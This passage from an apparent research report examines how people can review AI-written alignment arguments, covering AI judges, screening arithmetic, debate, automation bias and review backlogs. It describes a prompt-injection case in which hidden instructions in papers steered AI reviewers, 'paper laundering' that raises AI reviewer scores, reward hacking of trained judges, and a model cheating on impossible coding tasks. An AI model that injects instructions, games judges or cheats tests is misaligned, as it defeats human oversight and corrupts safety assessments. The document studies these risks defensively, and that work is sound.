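The evidence on enforcement supports him. Matthew Braham asked colleagues to tell human from AI-written hotel reviews, and they were right between 53% and 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Hotel reviews are short and formulaic, so philosophers may do better with a whole paper. But a rule also depends on honest disclosure. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* describes a study of more than 5,000 journals, which found that most articles with signs of AI use didn't disclose it, whether or not the journal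 had a policy, so a filter that relies on disclosure mostly removes the work of people who admit to using AI.

It also removes some good work. Bloom, in *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, repeats an example from the philosopher Ángel Pinillos, in which a medical journal turns down a cure for a deadly disease because AI wrote the paper. Most people would call that a grave mistake, and Bloom sees no reason to treat other valuable scholarship differently. But the example assumes the journal knows the cure works, whereas an editor has only a paper reporting one and must decide whether to spend hours checking it. In E-International Relations' *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, the editor found insights worth publishing in some partly AI-generated pieces, even though he became sick of reading AI text.

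Authorship is more useful as one input in estimating how likely an argument is to be flawed than as a reason to refuse it. A higher chance of a flaw gives a journal reason to read something else, but it gives a safety team that is about to rely on the argument reason to check it sooner.

A laboratory that automates its alignment research can't use human authorship to choose among arguments, because AI systems will have written nearly all of them. It could instead record which system wrote each argument, how that system's earlier arguments fared in review, and whether a named expert has read the argument and is willing to defend it. Schwitzgebel's worry about nodding along applies to that expert too, so the laboratory might ask the expert to restate the argument briefly in their own words, which would add perhaps an hour to each endorsement.

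## Can AI reviewers do the first pass?

An AI system can read an argument for less than a dollar, so a laboratory could have one read all 1,000 arguments a week and send only those that pass to human reviewers. How much this screening helps depends on how many flawed arguments it passes and how many sound ones it rejects.

### How closely models agree with experts

LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques, can also test AI judges. A model rates the critiques using the experts' rubric. According to Epoch AI, its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the dataset's creators estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

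*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are consistent. For instance, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with near copies of itself. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the other two for 20% each, which puts the index's ceiling at about 91.

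On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 (± 2.1). The best models were close to the ceiling on DTBench and well below it on LMCA and ACCoRD. If Opus 5 scored about 97 on DTBench and between 50 and 90 on ACCoRD, its LMCA score would be between 60 and 74. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

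Earlier models made some striking mistakes. The experts had scored the weak objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument at or near zero, but Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and credited it with spotting a well-known fallacy. Opus 4 had reached the wrong conclusion without much thought, which was typical of the models' errors at the time. Showing a model some rated examples first prevented some of these errors but not all.

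A high LMCA score means that a model's ratings resemble those of a few people, mostly those of Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. More than half have no second rating. Her colleagues largely agree with her, which is reassuring, but if they share a blind spot, a model with the same blind spot will score higher.

A model can also raise its score without following the arguments, because a critique's style partly predicts its rating. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, and the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. On the other hand, the team deliberately added critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed, and these may be harder to judge than ordinary arguments.

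The main problem with using the LMCA score for screening is that it is based on correlation, which doesn't reflect how lenient a model is. If a model rated every critique 0.2 too high, its LMCA score would be the same, but a screen that passed everything above 0.5 would let through many more weak arguments. A team therefore has to set the cut-off using its own sample of human ratings.

### Teaching a model to reject bad critiques

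In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported an attempt to train a better AI judge on expert ratings. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on LMCA ratings. The model rated each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning at length first. The researchers averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so a critique always received the same rating. Training shifted those probabilities towards the expert's rating and penalized small errors much less than large ones.

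Ranking error is roughly the share of pairs of critiques that a judge puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs that the expert rated far apart. Skipping the written reasoning made little difference to Qwen, whose error rose from 0.100 to 0.108. The error of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 rose somewhat more, from 0.050 to about 0.065.

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained model beat the original every time. It closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model.

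Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by AI models and 42 by people. Before training, the model rated 29% of the AI-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of the 100 that high.

Zero out of 58 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The trained model also ranked critiques better, so it had learned more than to stop giving high marks, which alone would have produced a zero.

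The difference between 29% and 10% suggests that fluent, confident machine prose misled the untrained model. Another possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that AI judges helped choose the model-written critiques for the dataset, so the bad ones that got in were somewhat more likely to be the kind that AI judges overrate. The researchers think this effect was fairly weak, because nobody chose critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

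The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, which suggests that it had learned more than to distrust a certain style. The advantage was less reliable in Mandarin, where the trained model did worse than the original model on two of the five test sets. The researchers had probably stopped training too early. They tried twelve passes through the training critiques instead of three on only one division of the data, and there the error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin. They add that a model could still be relying on a superficial cue that survives rewording.

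Before that longer run, the researchers had trained on 343 critiques from the same division. Rating those at 5 to 15 minutes each takes 29 to 86 reviewer-hours, which is less than one week's work for the ten-person team. The resulting judge can rate any number of critiques.

The next step would be to use such a judge as a reward model, which scores another model's arguments while that model is in training. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, because there are probably many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better. The drop to 0% applies to critiques that nobody had written with this judge in mind, and an AI trained to score well with it could produce very different ones.

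### A model judges its own counterexamples

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample, a case that the definition gets wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had AI models do this repeatedly, with one copy of a model attacking a definition of, say, "friend" or "to lie" and another copy repairing it after each attack. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, and Opus 4.5 judged them too.

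The five people accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, and Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. One counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected it, saying that this isn't a game. Opus 4.5 accepted it, citing how developmental psychologists and game theorists use the word.

Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict as an individual human rater 64% of the time. Two human raters agreed with each other 68% of the time on average, so by this measure the model did about as well as another philosopher would. But in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a person, Opus 4.5 accepted a counterexample that the person had rejected.

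Measured against individual human verdicts, these counts suggest that Opus 4.5, used as a screen, would have passed most of the counterexamples a person accepted and almost half of those a person rejected. Five people each judged 60 counterexamples, giving 300 verdicts, about 96 of which were acceptances. Opus 4.5 agreed with 84 of those acceptances (88%). It also accepted the counterexample in 96 of the 204 cases where the person had rejected it (47%).

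Repeating the process didn't help much either. In longer runs that mixed three companies' models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy as rated by Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about two rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Having models criticise and repair each other's arguments in a loop could therefore give people much more text to read without making the arguments any sounder.

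Opus 4.5 is several versions old, and newer models may be stricter. The study also can't show whether Opus 4.5 was more lenient towards its own work than it would have been towards others', because people rated only counterexamples it had written.

### What a screen saves

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 arguments are sound and 800 are flawed. A screen that passes 90% of the sound arguments and 10% of the flawed ones sends 180 + 80 = 260 to human reviewers, and 31% of those are flawed. If it instead passes 29% of the flawed arguments, as the untrained Qwen model did with bad machine-written critiques, it sends 180 + 232 = 412, and 56% of those are flawed.

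The table assumes nine reviewer-hours for each argument that people review. The last column also assumes that three independent readers each catch 30% of flaws, or 66% together, and never reject a sound argument.

| Screen | Sent to people | Share flawed | Reviewer-hours | Sound arguments lost | Share flawed after human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80% | 9,000 | 0 | 58% |
| Passes 90% of sound, 10% of flawed | 260 | 31% | 2,340 | 20 | 13% |
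| Passes 90% of sound, 29% of flawed | 412 | 56% | 3,708 | 20 | 31% |
| Passes 88% of sound, 47% of flawed (Opus 4.5's rates for counterexamples) | 551 | 68% | 4,959 | 25 | 42% |

The best of these screens saves 6,660 reviewer-hours a week, and the worst saves about 4,000. The final column matters at least as much as the hours, because human reviewers who miss a third of all flaws let through a lot of bad work when most of what they read is flawed. A screen reduces the share of flawed work that reaches them.

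Even with a screen, ten people can't do all the reviewing. At ten hours a week each, 2,340 hours would take 234 reviewers, down from 900 without a screen. The ten-person team can still review only about 11 arguments a week. If it picks them at random from the 260, about eight will be sound, compared with two if it picks from all 1,000.

The 90% and 10% rates are probably too optimistic for current models. If quality and ratings both follow bell curves, a judge would need an LMCA score of about 79 to reach those rates, after allowing for noise in the experts' ratings. A judge with a score of 70 that sent on the same number of arguments, 260, would miss about 47 of the 200 sound ones instead of 20. These figures are only a rough guide, because real ratings don't follow a bell curve and whole arguments are longer than the critiques in LMCA.

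The results also depend heavily on how many of the arguments are sound. If half of the 1,000 are sound, 10% of the arguments that pass the first screen are flawed. If only 20 are sound, 84% of those that pass are flawed, even though the screen is just as accurate.

Finding sound arguments that a screen has wrongly rejected takes a lot of reviewer time. The first screen rejects 740 arguments, 20 of which are sound. A reviewer who reads 100 of the rejected arguments for two hours each will spend 200 hours and find about three sound ones.

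Checking the rejects would take much less time if the screen gave a reason for each rejection that a person could verify quickly. At five minutes each, the 740 rejects would take 62 reviewer-hours. This could rescue many of the 20 sound arguments if the screen rejected them for a misquotation or contradiction that isn't there. The Aunt Dahlia example shows the limit of this approach. Opus 4's reason for praising the bad objection was short, clear and wrong, and a hurried checker might well have agreed with it.

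The arithmetic also applies only if the screen is used just to reject arguments, and humans still review the ones that pass. Treating a pass as approval would mean relying on 260 arguments, 80 of which are flawed. A safety team that was going to use the arguments anyway should be most careful about this, because a flawed argument that passes could skip human review.

### When the author and the screen make the same mistakes

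If the screen's errors and the reviewers' errors are independent, as the table assumes, people catch 66% of the flaws that the screen misses. But a screen that is good at catching obvious flaws leaves the persuasive ones for people. If each reader notices only 15% of those, three readers catch 39%, and the share of flawed arguments after human review rises from 13% to 21%.

A second AI screen has a similar problem. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it cuts the 80 remaining flawed arguments to 8, but also rejects another 18 sound ones. If half of the 80 get past it for the same reasons they got past the first screen, those 40 remain. Running the same model twice probably adds little, and models from different companies may also share errors because they are trained on much of the same text.

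Another worry with AI-written papers is that a screening model may prefer writing like its own. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites evidence that language models seem to favour machine-written papers mainly because they are too lenient towards weak papers in general. Opus 4.5's generosity with counterexamples fits that explanation. The Qwen results suggest otherwise, since the untrained model overrated bad machine-written critiques more often than equally bad human ones, but the way those critiques were selected may explain some of the difference.

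Raising the cut-off or training the AI reviewer on human ratings can reduce general leniency. But if the AI reviewer shares a false assumption with the author, it will give the argument a high score, and raising the cut-off won't filter it out. Only a reader who doesn't share the assumption will object.

An author can also keep submitting new versions of a flawed argument until one passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. Rewording alone wouldn't work against the Qwen judge, which gave nearly the same rating to a critique and its paraphrase even before training. AI reviewers of whole papers seem easier to sway. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes "paper laundering", in which an author has a language model rewrite a paper once, with no special instructions about the reviewer,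 and the paper then gets higher scores from AI reviewers. No conference policy forbids this, and authors can openly say that they used AI to improve their writing.

A cruder trick is prompt injection, or hiding instructions to the AI reviewer in the text of the paper. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment and found that current models remain susceptible. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning used this weakness to enforce a ban on AI use by some reviewers. They hid text in the papers telling any AI system to include certain phrases in its review. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, this caught about 2% of the authors, who also had to act as reviewers, and the conference rejected their papers. A laboratory can strip hidden text from its own AI systems' arguments fairly easily, but this doesn't help against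 laundering, which doesn't rely on hidden text.

### What conferences and journals have tried

The largest trial of AI reviewing so far was at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and were ready within a day. At six hours each, the same number of human reviews would take reviewers about 138,000 hours.

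The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, so they didn't filter anything. In the organisers' survey, respondents rated them above the human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. About 47% of the reviewers said the AI review had caught something that people would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed something that people would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation. A common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. This is worrying for conceptual work, where reviewers often agree that an objection is correct but disagree about how much it matters.

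The organisers also tested their system on errors planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The system found more of them than a model given a single simple prompt. However, a language model had written the errors, so the test is weak evidence of how well the system finds mistakes that language models don't recognise as mistakes.

King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews now beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged those human reviews unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI preferred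 the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

Better-looking reviews would be enough to make AI useful to authors, but a screen has to discard the right arguments. A review can be thorough and well organised and still miss a fatal error. Most of the papers in these comparisons also rely on data. The LMCA score is still the result closest to conceptual research, and the best models fall well short of the experts' ceiling on it.

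Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, came closer to the arrangement a laboratory would use. AI systems were the papers' main authors, and AI reviewers assessed the submissions before human experts looked at the most promising ones. If the AI authors and reviewers shared a mistake, the reviewers could present it to the experts as a strength or keep a good paper from reaching them.

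The Alignment Journal plans a more cautious approach, in which AI flags problems that an editor can check before a paper goes to reviewers, such as a mathematical mistake or a failure to mention a standard counterargument. At first, the editor will receive the flags only as information. If they prove accurate, the journal may send flagged papers straight back to their authors, who could resubmit after fixing the problems or explaining why the flags were wrong. That would shift some of the work of checking from reviewers to authors.

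The journal also expects to give reviewers a detailed AI report, but only after they have submitted their own. A specialised service charges about $30 for such a report, around 1% of the $3,000 the journal plans to spend on each paper. Reviewers will sometimes waste time finding problems the AI report also lists, but the editor will get opinions the report hasn't influenced and can see which flaws only the reviewers or only the AI system found. Showing reviewers the report first would save some hours but make them more likely to rely on it.

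If the AI's report is held back, it can't work as a screen, because every paper still gets a full human review. A team with 1,000 arguments a week could instead use the AI to discard most of them, then hide its comments on the rest until the human reviewers have written theirs.

### Can debate put a limit on human checking?

Screening reduces the number of arguments that people read, but each one still takes just as long to review. AI debate is meant to reduce the time per argument by leaving a person only one disputed point to judge.

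Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) put this idea into mathematical form as doubly-efficient debate. It covers problems that a person could in principle solve by making a long series of small judgements. One AI system writes out the series, and an opposing system points to a step it considers wrong. The person then checks only that step. Under the theory's conditions, the number of human judgements stays small however long the series is, and the honest system doesn't need vastly more computing power than it would take to solve the problem.

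Checking every step of a 200-step argument, at 15 minutes each, would take 50 reviewer-hours. Checking only one disputed step in each of 1,000 such arguments would take 250 reviewer-hours, which is more than the ten-person team has in a week but far less than 9,000. If each disputed step took 1 to 2.25 reviewer-hours, as a short critique did in the LMCA raters' agreement test, the total would be 1,000 to 2,250 hours.

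A dishonest system can spread an error across many claims that each look plausible, so an honest system may be unable to identify the wrong step. Prover–estimator debate is a proposed method that tries to deal with this. One system breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The first system then challenges an estimate, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. The method's guarantee requires, among other things, that tiny changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

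Both results concern how much human effort is needed, and both assume that the remaining human judgements are reliable. If a person judges the disputed step correctly only 80% of the time, the debate can't be much more reliable than that. A majority vote of three such people would be right about 90% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% if they always made the same mistakes. The disputed step is also likely to be one of the hardest in the argument, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary steps will probably overstate their accuracy on this one.

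## What goes wrong when review falls behind?

Screening and debate reduce how much people have to read, but ten reviewers would still have far more arguments than they can cover. Software companies have already had this problem. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized company asked each of its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

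### Approval without comment

The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, so the company reached its target. Total output rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it, and approved about half without comment in both periods. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could apparently read only a fixed amount carefully, and most of the extra work got a quick approval or no human review. Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human reviewer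 grew about ninefold.

Code quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change also fell a little. If lax review had let in much more bad code, developers should have had to undo more of it. Reviewers also weren't especially lenient towards AI-written changes, writing about 9% more comments on them than on comparable changes without the company's AI label.

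But He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A steady merge rate means little if the people or programs deciding what to merge have become more lenient. A revert shows only that somebody noticed a problem and thought it bad enough to undo the change. Neither measure captures service failures or code that will be hard to maintain, and developers may have used AI mostly for safer changes. Conceptual research lacks even these rough signals. Bad code can crash or fail a test, but a false premise about how a future AI system will behave can remain in the literature for years without causing visible problems.

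Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. The rate would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote the same number of comments on nearly three times as much code. The share of changes without signs of AI use that had a human reviewer stayed at about 80%, so a manager watching only that number would have missed the drop in comments.

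Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since AI-written code may be longer. But some people inside the laboratories also describe paying less attention to code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Deferring to the machine

By the end of the study, most of the software company's pull requests came with an AI review. People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2011) reviewed the research, mainly from healthcare, and found that computer advice usually improved overall performance but also introduced new errors that often went unrecognised. A reviewer with an AI report could accept a wrong verdict, or overlook a flaw because the report didn't mention it.

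*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise helped a lot, but even they got more than half of those cases wrong.

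*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much smaller effect among pathologists, who estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample before they saw the AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement in favour of wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. But committing to an answer first may have protected the pathologists, and it may also protect reviewers who write their reports before they see the AI's.

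Heavy workloads and time limits make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. If so, reviewers with a backlog would be more prone to it. But the pathologists deferred to wrong advice equally often with and without time pressure, though their errors were larger when they had to hurry.

The reasoning problems in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) are closer to conceptual work. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions that had a tempting wrong answer and could consult an AI system. They accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Money and time pressure changed how well people did overall, but Shaw and Nave found that faulty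 advice still made them less accurate. Most people could have checked these short puzzles in a minute or two. Checking a long argument takes far more effort, so reviewers may be even more tempted to defer.

Warning reviewers about the problem probably isn't enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

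### Flaws that reviewers rarely meet

Reviewers may also become worse at finding flaws as the arguments improve and flaws become rarer. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in images. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

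In 1,000 images, that is 35 missed objects out of 500 in the first case and 3 out of 10 in the second. So reviewers of mostly sound arguments would miss fewer flaws in total, but each flaw would be about four times as likely to get through. A team could also overestimate its detection rate. If it measured a 93% rate on a bad batch and assumed the same rate for a good one, it would find seven flaws and estimate that it had missed about half a flaw, when it had missed three.

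One explanation for missing rare targets is that people habitually answer "nothing there" too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to wandering attention instead. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises later experiments by Wolfe's group. Having two people search together didn't help, nor did forcing slower answers. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, did help, but they also produced more false alarms. This is some support for occasionally giving reviewers batches full of planted flaws and telling them which ones they missed.

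These searches take seconds, and reading an argument takes hours, so the size of the effect may be quite different. Flaws in AI-written conceptual arguments are also probably too common at present for rarity to be a general problem, but a particular kind of flaw can still be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who constantly sees vague definitions and missing citations will be ready for those but may not notice an error that turns up once in a thousand arguments.

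### What approval leaves behind

The flaws that survive review tend to be the subtle ones. Suppose 20 of 100 arguments are flawed, ten obviously and ten subtly, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the subtle ones. On average, they would miss one obvious flaw and nine subtle ones. Developers then train the AI system to make its next batch resemble the accepted arguments, and repeat the process for the batch after that.

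| Batch | Flawed arguments per 100 | Flaws caught per 100 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Second | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Third | 9 | 1 | 11% |

Training has roughly halved the number of flaws in the arguments. But reviewers now find 90% fewer flaws, so anyone who judges by that number will greatly overestimate the improvement.

Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. Human researchers also write to please referees, but the pressure on AI systems is stronger because developers can train them directly on human approval.

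The example may understate what reviewers can still see. Many of recent models' failings are blatant. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat 45% of the time. Training evidently hasn't yet removed all the errors that people can notice. The argument about optimisation pressure is a prediction about which errors will remain once developers have fixed the noticeable ones.

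### Building on unread work

An unread argument does more harm once other work depends on it. So far, people have usually designed the measures that AI agents try to improve, such as the 0-to-1 scale in the weak-to-strong experiment. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start designing their own measures. If one of these measures has a hidden flaw, every later study that tries to raise its score will inherit the flaw.

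Such a mistake takes much more work to fix when review is delayed. Suppose two new arguments rely on a flawed one in the first month, two more rely on each of those in the second month, and so on. After six months, 126 arguments depend on the original. Reviewing the original at the start would have taken nine reviewer-hours. Rechecking all 126 at the same rate would take 1,134 hours, or more than 11 weeks for a team with 100 reviewer-hours a week. Many of those arguments might hold without the flawed premise, but somebody would have to work out which ones.

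### Ten favourable studies

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about what happens when people combine all this research to make a decision. They imagine a programme in which people and AI agents study how to align the next generation of agents. If the resulting overall safety assessment is good enough, developers deploy the next system, which then helps to assess its own successor.

Such an assessment can be confident and wrong even if every person and AI system involved is trying to get it right. Reviewers may have missed errors in some of the studies. Even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty, the people combining them may treat them as more independent than they are.

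A hypothetical example shows how much the second mistake can matter. Assessors start with even odds that a system is safe, and ten studies then all give favourable results. A favourable result has a probability of 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it isn't, so each one doubles the odds of safety. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results raise the odds to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this is false, and in that case each study has a 0.8 chance of looking favourable whether or not the system is safe. If the system is safe, the probability of ten favourable results is still

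0.8^10 ≈ 0.107.

If it isn't safe, the probability is

0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.0108.

The odds are therefore about 10 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 9% instead of 0.1%.

| Favourable studies | Odds of safety if independent | Odds with a 10% chance that the shared assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
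| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 20 | About a million to 1 | 10 to 1 |

However many studies of this kind the AI agents produce, the odds never pass 10 to 1. A single favourable study that didn't need the shared assumption would double the odds to about 20 to 1. The ten results also raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%. Even a safe system would get ten favourable results out of ten only about 11% of the time, so assessors also have reason to ask whether somebody left out the unfavourable ones.

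Reviewing the studies one at a time may not reveal the problem. A team that is behind may well put off comparing them, because comparing them doesn't clear any study from the queue.

Mistakes can also carry over from one generation of AI systems to the next. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five assessments will. After the first mistake, a dangerous system would be helping to assess its successors, which would make later assessments less reliable.

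### Does later work correct the errors?

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has always had careless reviewers and has progressed anyway. Physicists made many bad judgements, but other physicists tested their ideas and dropped the ones that failed. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

They reply that alignment may not allow a safe second attempt. If an overly optimistic assessment leads people to deploy a misaligned system, they may discover the mistake only when the system does something catastrophic.

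This argument is persuasive for a system that could do irreversible harm, but less so for weaker ones. If capabilities grow in small steps, a bad assumption might first cause a recoverable incident. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents involved models that developers hadn't publicly deployed. Developers can learn from such incidents before releasing a model, but the incidents also show that an unreleased model can cause trouble. There may also be no mild warning, because an assumption could hold for every weaker system and first fail in one that is too powerful to stop.

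People can correct many conceptual mistakes without deploying anything. A philosopher can refute a bad definition of deception with a single counterexample. But somebody has to read the definition carefully enough to think of one, so this kind of correction also takes reviewers' time. Reviewers who can't keep up with new arguments are unlikely to spend many hours rereading old ones.

### Delaying the decision

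An institution that falls behind on review can delay the decision that depends on the unread work. If a safety assessment rests on 200 arguments, the ten-person team needs 18 weeks to review them at nine reviewer-hours each. Waiting helps only if the list of arguments stays fixed, because the backlog keeps growing while new work arrives faster than the team can review it.

How long to wait for review depends on the stakes. Suppose review would cut the chance of a disastrous release from 9% to 5%. If the disaster would be as bad as 1,000 weeks of delay, waiting up to 40 weeks is worthwhile. If it would be only as bad as 100 weeks of delay, the limit falls to four weeks. Delay is most attractive when a mistake would be irreversible, because a late release loses some benefits but leaves other options open.

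The main argument against waiting for review to catch up is that other developers may not wait. A careful company could lose its lead to one that reviews less, and the riskier system would then arrive first. Delay also holds back systems that might help with the reviewing. And if reviewers spend the extra weeks approving arguments without reading them properly, the delay achieves little.

### Limiting output to what people can review

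A second option is to produce less. A laboratory whose reviewers can cover 11 arguments a week could accept only 11 from its AI systems. It could then use about 90 times as much computing power on each argument as it would if it produced 1,000, letting the AI systems look for objections and discard their own weaker attempts.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a version of this for AI laboratories, called comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it. The people responsible then have to explain it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without an AI system to answer for them. They get little notice, so they can't cram. If they don't understand the work well enough, its development and any release that depends on it stop until they do. After repeated failures, a whole unit's authority to release anything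 can be suspended.

Auditors would check only a sample. If a quarter of the projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance would require 90 audits. With two auditors and three researchers in each meeting, 17 audits would take about 128 person-hours of meetings, plus the auditors' preparation, which could easily take longer.

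No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge several risks. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for money or access may be reluctant to fail it, and competition may push laboratories to weaken the standard. In conceptual research, people can also understand an argument perfectly and still be wrong to accept it. Nineteenth-century physicists who believed in the aether, for example, could have explained it very well. An audit would still be useful for catching researchers who had stopped reading their AI systems' work, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that everyone involved shared.

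A limit also wastes good work, because nobody will read the week's best argument if it arrives after the limit is reached. Managers may find such a rule hard to defend, because the work they lose is easier to notice than the errors they avoid. The software company that He and colleagues studied had a target for output but apparently none for review. The researchers recommend that companies also set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person's approval.

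### Asking for arguments that are easier to check

Institutions can also refuse arguments that take too long to review. They might require a short statement of the conclusion and the premises it depends on, with the most doubtful step marked. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest making AI agents point out their important decisions. If this cut the time per argument from nine reviewer-hours to three, the ten-person team could review 33 arguments a week instead of 11, which is still only about 3% of 1,000.

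*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced this over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A worked counterexample meets that condition because the reader can see at once whether it fits the definition. Three paragraphs arguing that a future system will probably share human values may not, since judging them could take as much thought as answering the question from scratch.

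If work must be brief to be accepted, AI systems may also learn to leave out awkward premises. An argument with four numbered steps looks easy to check, but its flaw may be in an unstated fifth step. Compactification can hide flaws in the same way.

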